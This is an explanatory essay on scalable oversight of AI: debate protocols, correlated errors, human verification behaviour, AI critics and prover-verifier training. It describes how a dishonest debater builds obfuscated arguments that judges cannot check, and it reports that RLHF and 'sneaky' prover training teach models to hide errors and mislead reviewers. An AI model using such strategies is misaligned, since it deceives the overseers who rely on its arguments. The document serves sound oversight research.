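Random checks are useful when reviewers don't know where the flaw is, but a second AI system that does know could point to it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a wrong step. For a computation of about a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

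This theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. In an *obfuscated argument*, such as Barnes and Christiano's RSA-2048 example, neither debater can find the flaw, though both know the conclusion is wrong.

They also describe a general way to build such arguments. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a related statement that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the statement is true and supports the answer, then defends the statement the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several substantial false claims to build on, without ever having to know which claims are false.

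The honest opponent of a long, flawed argument can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In the physics debates, the partly expanded honest arguments had 20 to 30 or more statements. To reach the right verdict, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random searching would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be small enough to search, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to make it wrong.

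*Prover-estimator debate* is a reply to this problem, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
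4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, provided she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't tell which probability to attack, so she will most likely pick a true sub-claim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 1 point, so she earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

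This protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can assign low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε for some modest number ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation between judges.) If the conclusion is that most papers in a field support a claim, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. For a chain of 20 steps that must all be right, ρ is 20, because each step could be wrong on a different occasion. Arguments suited to the weakest-link rule are therefore among the least stable.

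Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable, and that it rejects both. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. The bound on Bob's calculations also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* sub-claims in a round, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a billion billion for twenty. The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

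The newer method by Li and colleagues is simpler. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or draws a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of drawing a false sub-claim at each level. If each claim rests on 99 papers, a tree with three levels has nearly a million statements at the bottom. With ρ equal to 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, and repeating it many times makes success almost certain.

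They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts on individual questions. When every step in a chain must hold, ρ equals the number of steps, and the saving disappears. Somebody then has to restructure the argument so that it depends less on each step, find a faster way to locate flaws, or check everything.

### Contested steps and shared errors

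In the debate theorems, the person's answer to the final, simple question is correct by definition. Bowkis and colleagues object that in AI safety research some of these questions will stay hard however finely the work is divided, and experts will disagree about them. REVEAL's annotators could not settle every reasoning step they labelled, even though those steps were much easier.

One contested step can limit the benefit of adding judges. Suppose experts split evenly on one step of a sound 20-step argument and wrongly reject each of the others 5% of the time. With one judge per step, the weakest-link rule rejects the argument 81% of the time. With a majority vote of three independent judges on each step, the rate falls to 56%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%.

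Bowkis and colleagues' other objection is that errors in different parts of an argument are often connected. Their example is a set of ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong (an invented figure). If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten. A reviewer could judge every paper and its uncertainty correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

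They expect this to be worse for AI-written research, because copies of a model share their training and can produce far more papers than people can. Human reviewers also share biases. Reading only a few key papers makes the connections easier to follow, but then the reviewer has to trust whoever chose them. The junction argument has a small version of the problem, because both accident figures come from police tables. If the police undercount minor accidents, both premises are wrong, and a reviewer who checks each against its table will pass both.

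Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection. In the current version, Bob can say that several sub-claims are likely to be wrong together, and the definition of stability allows for any pattern of correlated errors among them. The protocol does not correct for bias in the human judge, whose answers at the end decide who wins.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that decomposition helps when the parts are sufficiently easier to judge than the whole, and the weakest-link formula gives an idea of how much easier they must be. Suppose a person who reads complete 20-step answers wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones. For a review with one judge per step to do no worse, each judge can wrongly reject only about 1.1% of sound steps and must be at least as likely as the whole-answer reader to catch a flaw. That may be realistic for arithmetic or for finding a number in a table. It is much harder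 to believe for a step like "the redesign caused the fall in accidents", which contains all the difficulty of the original question.

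## Getting reviewers to check more carefully

The formulas for combining judgments assume that reviewers check each step. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% of whom agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. But participants in Kim's experiment, who could open the sources with one click, left them unopened on about three questions in four. Pyae also found no detectable link between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they said they checked (a correlation of 0.01). This finding relies on self-reports, but it suggests that making people more distrustful may not make them check more.

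### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In a simplified form, a check is worthwhile when

*e* × *r* × *v* > *c*

where *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *r* the chance that the check exposes the error, *v* the value of avoiding the error and *c* the effort. An explanation should therefore help only if checking it takes clearly less effort than doing the task from scratch.

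One experiment tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In large mazes (50 squares by 50), participants who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw only the suggested exit. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference, presumably because people could solve a small maze about as quickly as they could check a route.

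The same route written out as directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. Readers had to trace it onto the maze themselves. A decomposed argument has a similar problem if it gives a page number and leaves the reader to find the sentence.

Higher pay also led people to follow fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. In another experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so checking perfectly instead of accepting every suggestion would earn someone at most 0.25 cents more per maze on average at the low rate and 12.5 cents more at the high rate. Showing the route had a larger estimated effect than the fiftyfold increase in pay (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model).

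In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but a system that could mark its errors so reliably could also correct them.

The mazes were an unusually favourable case because following the route always exposed the error. In the junction argument, someone can follow "accidents fell, so the redesign worked" without seeing an obvious sign of an error.

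Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare checking to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. An AI can prove that a maze has a way out by highlighting the path, but if it says there is no way out, it has no path to show, and the person has to search the maze. Omissions in an argument are hard to check for the same reason, since no single line can prove that nothing is missing.

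Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They judge that in 24 cases the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. Most of these explanations only showed which features had influenced the AI. People and AI together did no better in 21 of these cases, and in the other three they did just as well without the explanation. They did better together in the five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer.

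The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were public. One of the five successes is also open to doubt. It comes from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people asked a chatbot about exam questions. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they had longer conversations. They may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest, which takes no skill at checking.

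### Making people commit or wait

Another approach is to stop people from accepting an answer immediately. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them, and it covers only the choice of which ingredient to replace.

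| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Click, wait or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The delays and commitments made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people with no AI. They also rejected more good suggestions, so overall accuracy did not improve. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% otherwise.

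Requiring reviewers to wait 30 seconds before each step would add ten minutes to a 20-step argument, while requiring a click would add almost nothing. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the system at 3.72 with the delays and commitments and 3.91 without them, and their willingness to use it often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant, but people found the system more complex with these additions. People who trusted and liked the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong.

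Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion probably helps only people who know something about the question. Without the AI, people picked the right ingredient from a list of ten about half the time, so they had a reasonable answer of their own to compare with the suggestion.

### When errors are rare

Under the effort account, reviewers should check less as AI systems improve. If the share of wrong answers falls from 25% to 1%, each check is worth a twenty-fifth as much, unless the remaining errors do more harm. The maze and meal experiments kept the share of wrong suggestions between 20% and 25%, and people in the maze experiments also saw the AI make mistakes during practice. So these experiments don't show how much people check when errors are rare, and direct evidence about written arguments is hard to find.

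One possible remedy is to plant errors in the work. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 steps to check and ten of them are flawed. Adding 90 flawed steps gives reviewers 9% more to check and raises the share of flawed steps from 1% to about 9%. The organisers can tell reviewers afterwards which planted errors they missed, or pay them for those they caught, so that checking is regularly rewarded.

Planted errors also show how well the review is working. If reviewers catch 63 of the 90, their detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If they also find seven natural errors, about three more probably remain. This estimate assumes that natural errors are as hard to find as planted ones, but the evidence on planted errors gives good reason to doubt that.

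Planting errors also has drawbacks. Reviewers who expect more errors will probably reject steps more readily, and with 990 sound steps, each extra percentage point of false alarms means about ten more wrongly rejected steps. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the argument. An experiment that varies the share of errors, with and without planted ones, could test whether planting keeps reviewers of arguments alert.

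### AI critics

An AI critic makes checking easier by pointing to passages that may be wrong. In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries of long texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some people also saw eight criticisms from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers, and these writers later judged which criticisms of their summaries were valid.

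| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critic model helped people find many more flaws, and the share of their criticisms that were valid changed little. But people made more criticisms, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. People took slightly longer with the critic, mainly because they had more to write. Most of the model's criticisms pointed out something the summary had left out, which is promising because people are poor at noticing omissions.

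The researchers also compared how well the models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. The models seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't describe, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in larger models. A critique that mentions no flaws is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied reviews of computer code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. OpenAI's model CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than they did, but it also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than reviewers alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT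 but more than unaided reviewers.

Reviewers who used the critic started from its list of comments. They kept or deleted its comments more often than they added their own. This helps remove invented bugs, but it also means a bug the critic misses may get little attention.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person agreed that it was serious 24% of the time. Without the critic, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but a critic is still useful for choosing which answers to check again.

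Later studies have looked more closely at what the AI should show. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid online workers judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The system judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. People's judgments replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time.

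| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence for the people | 91.3% |

Judging by the last row, people were right on about 85% of the uncertain sentences when the AI gave them search results and quotations. Also showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Si and colleagues found a similar effect with ChatGPT's explanations.

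The benefit disappeared as the workers became more practised. Evidence alone stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them perform worse. A one-day trial could therefore make a critic look more useful than it would be to someone who reviews every week.

Another idea is to have people judge a criticism of an answer, or a criticism of that criticism, in the hope that each level is easier to judge than the last. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judging a small model's work on Chinese exam mathematics were right 53.1% of the time at the first level of criticism and 56.3% at the second, compared with 46.1% and 47.7% for the model itself one level earlier. The percentages are consistent with 128 judgments each, which would give a margin of error of about 9 points, so these gains could be chance. On an English exam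 with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer and 15 to judge at the second level.

The newest results are encouraging but small. In a short, timed task, *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for inspecting large sets of AI-written explanations, helped people find more problematic explanations than a simpler tool did. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a possible side effect of using AI critiques. Four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one paper and four people, but if a shared critic does make reviewers agree more, their mistakes will be more alike, and a majority vote will correct fewer of them.

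### When more research makes people surer of a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* tested two kinds of help in contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, subjects that participants knew little about. In both studies, the AI's first answer was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time".

The first study had 192 participants, who each answered four two-choice questions. They guessed an answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, for about seven minutes per question. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always copying the model's first answer.

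People who read the opposing arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did clearly better on questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. In 72 conversations across both groups, the model's first answer was wrong but the person ended up with the right one. In 40 of these, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. A more consistent model would give people fewer chances to get past its errors in either of these ways.

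People in the second study had internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of research questions from GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it.

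The list may have failed partly because experts judged only about 40% of its questions likely to help. It also gave people more to read and may have distracted them from better ideas of their own. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave, everyone earned an extra $15 per correct answer and the disadvantage disappeared, but people without the list still scored 74%. Higher pay had helped people with the mazes, where they could check the route with enough effort, but here it apparently couldn't make up for a lack of knowledge.

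Most worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that finding support for any of its claims made people more confident. Reviewers of decomposed arguments may be especially prone to this. A reviewer who confirms 19 of 20 premises has some reason to trust the system more, but the conclusion may still fail if the twentieth is false.

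Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing the AI's answer may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the weakest researchers' scores. A team with a few very good reviewers could reasonably have them investigate the question before they see the AI's argument.

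Neither form of help beat consulting the model, because people mostly followed its answer and, when they didn't, lost about as many right answers as they gained. Jain and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving people only the sentences that the AI was unsure about and that people judged better than the AI did.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

A developer could instead try to make the argument easier to check. Rewarding a model for answers people approve of is a risky way to do this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that it can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a small AI checker in place of people during training.

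Researchers first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The alternative training ran in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
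2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns more for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns more for convincing incorrect ones.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, so that it learns to resist the latest tricks.

Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct, though fewer than after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

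The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. A verifier seems to be a useful stand-in for a hurried person only if it can follow a clear solution but not an unclear one.

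People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell too. Early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain only a single sentence wrongly translated into an equation. This result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as flawed. If it holds, the same training produces both clearer correct solutions and better-hidden errors, and developers would have to make sure they released only the helpful role.

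These results cover school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer during training. No such program exists for a claim such as "the redesign made the junction safer", so the method would need another source of correct answers. The human judges also had only 45 seconds, and a solution that is clearer at a glance may help less when a reviewer has ten minutes.

To avoid the legibility tax, Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the model reason in any form and then having it write a separate proof for the reader. That proof could be written as a decomposed argument.
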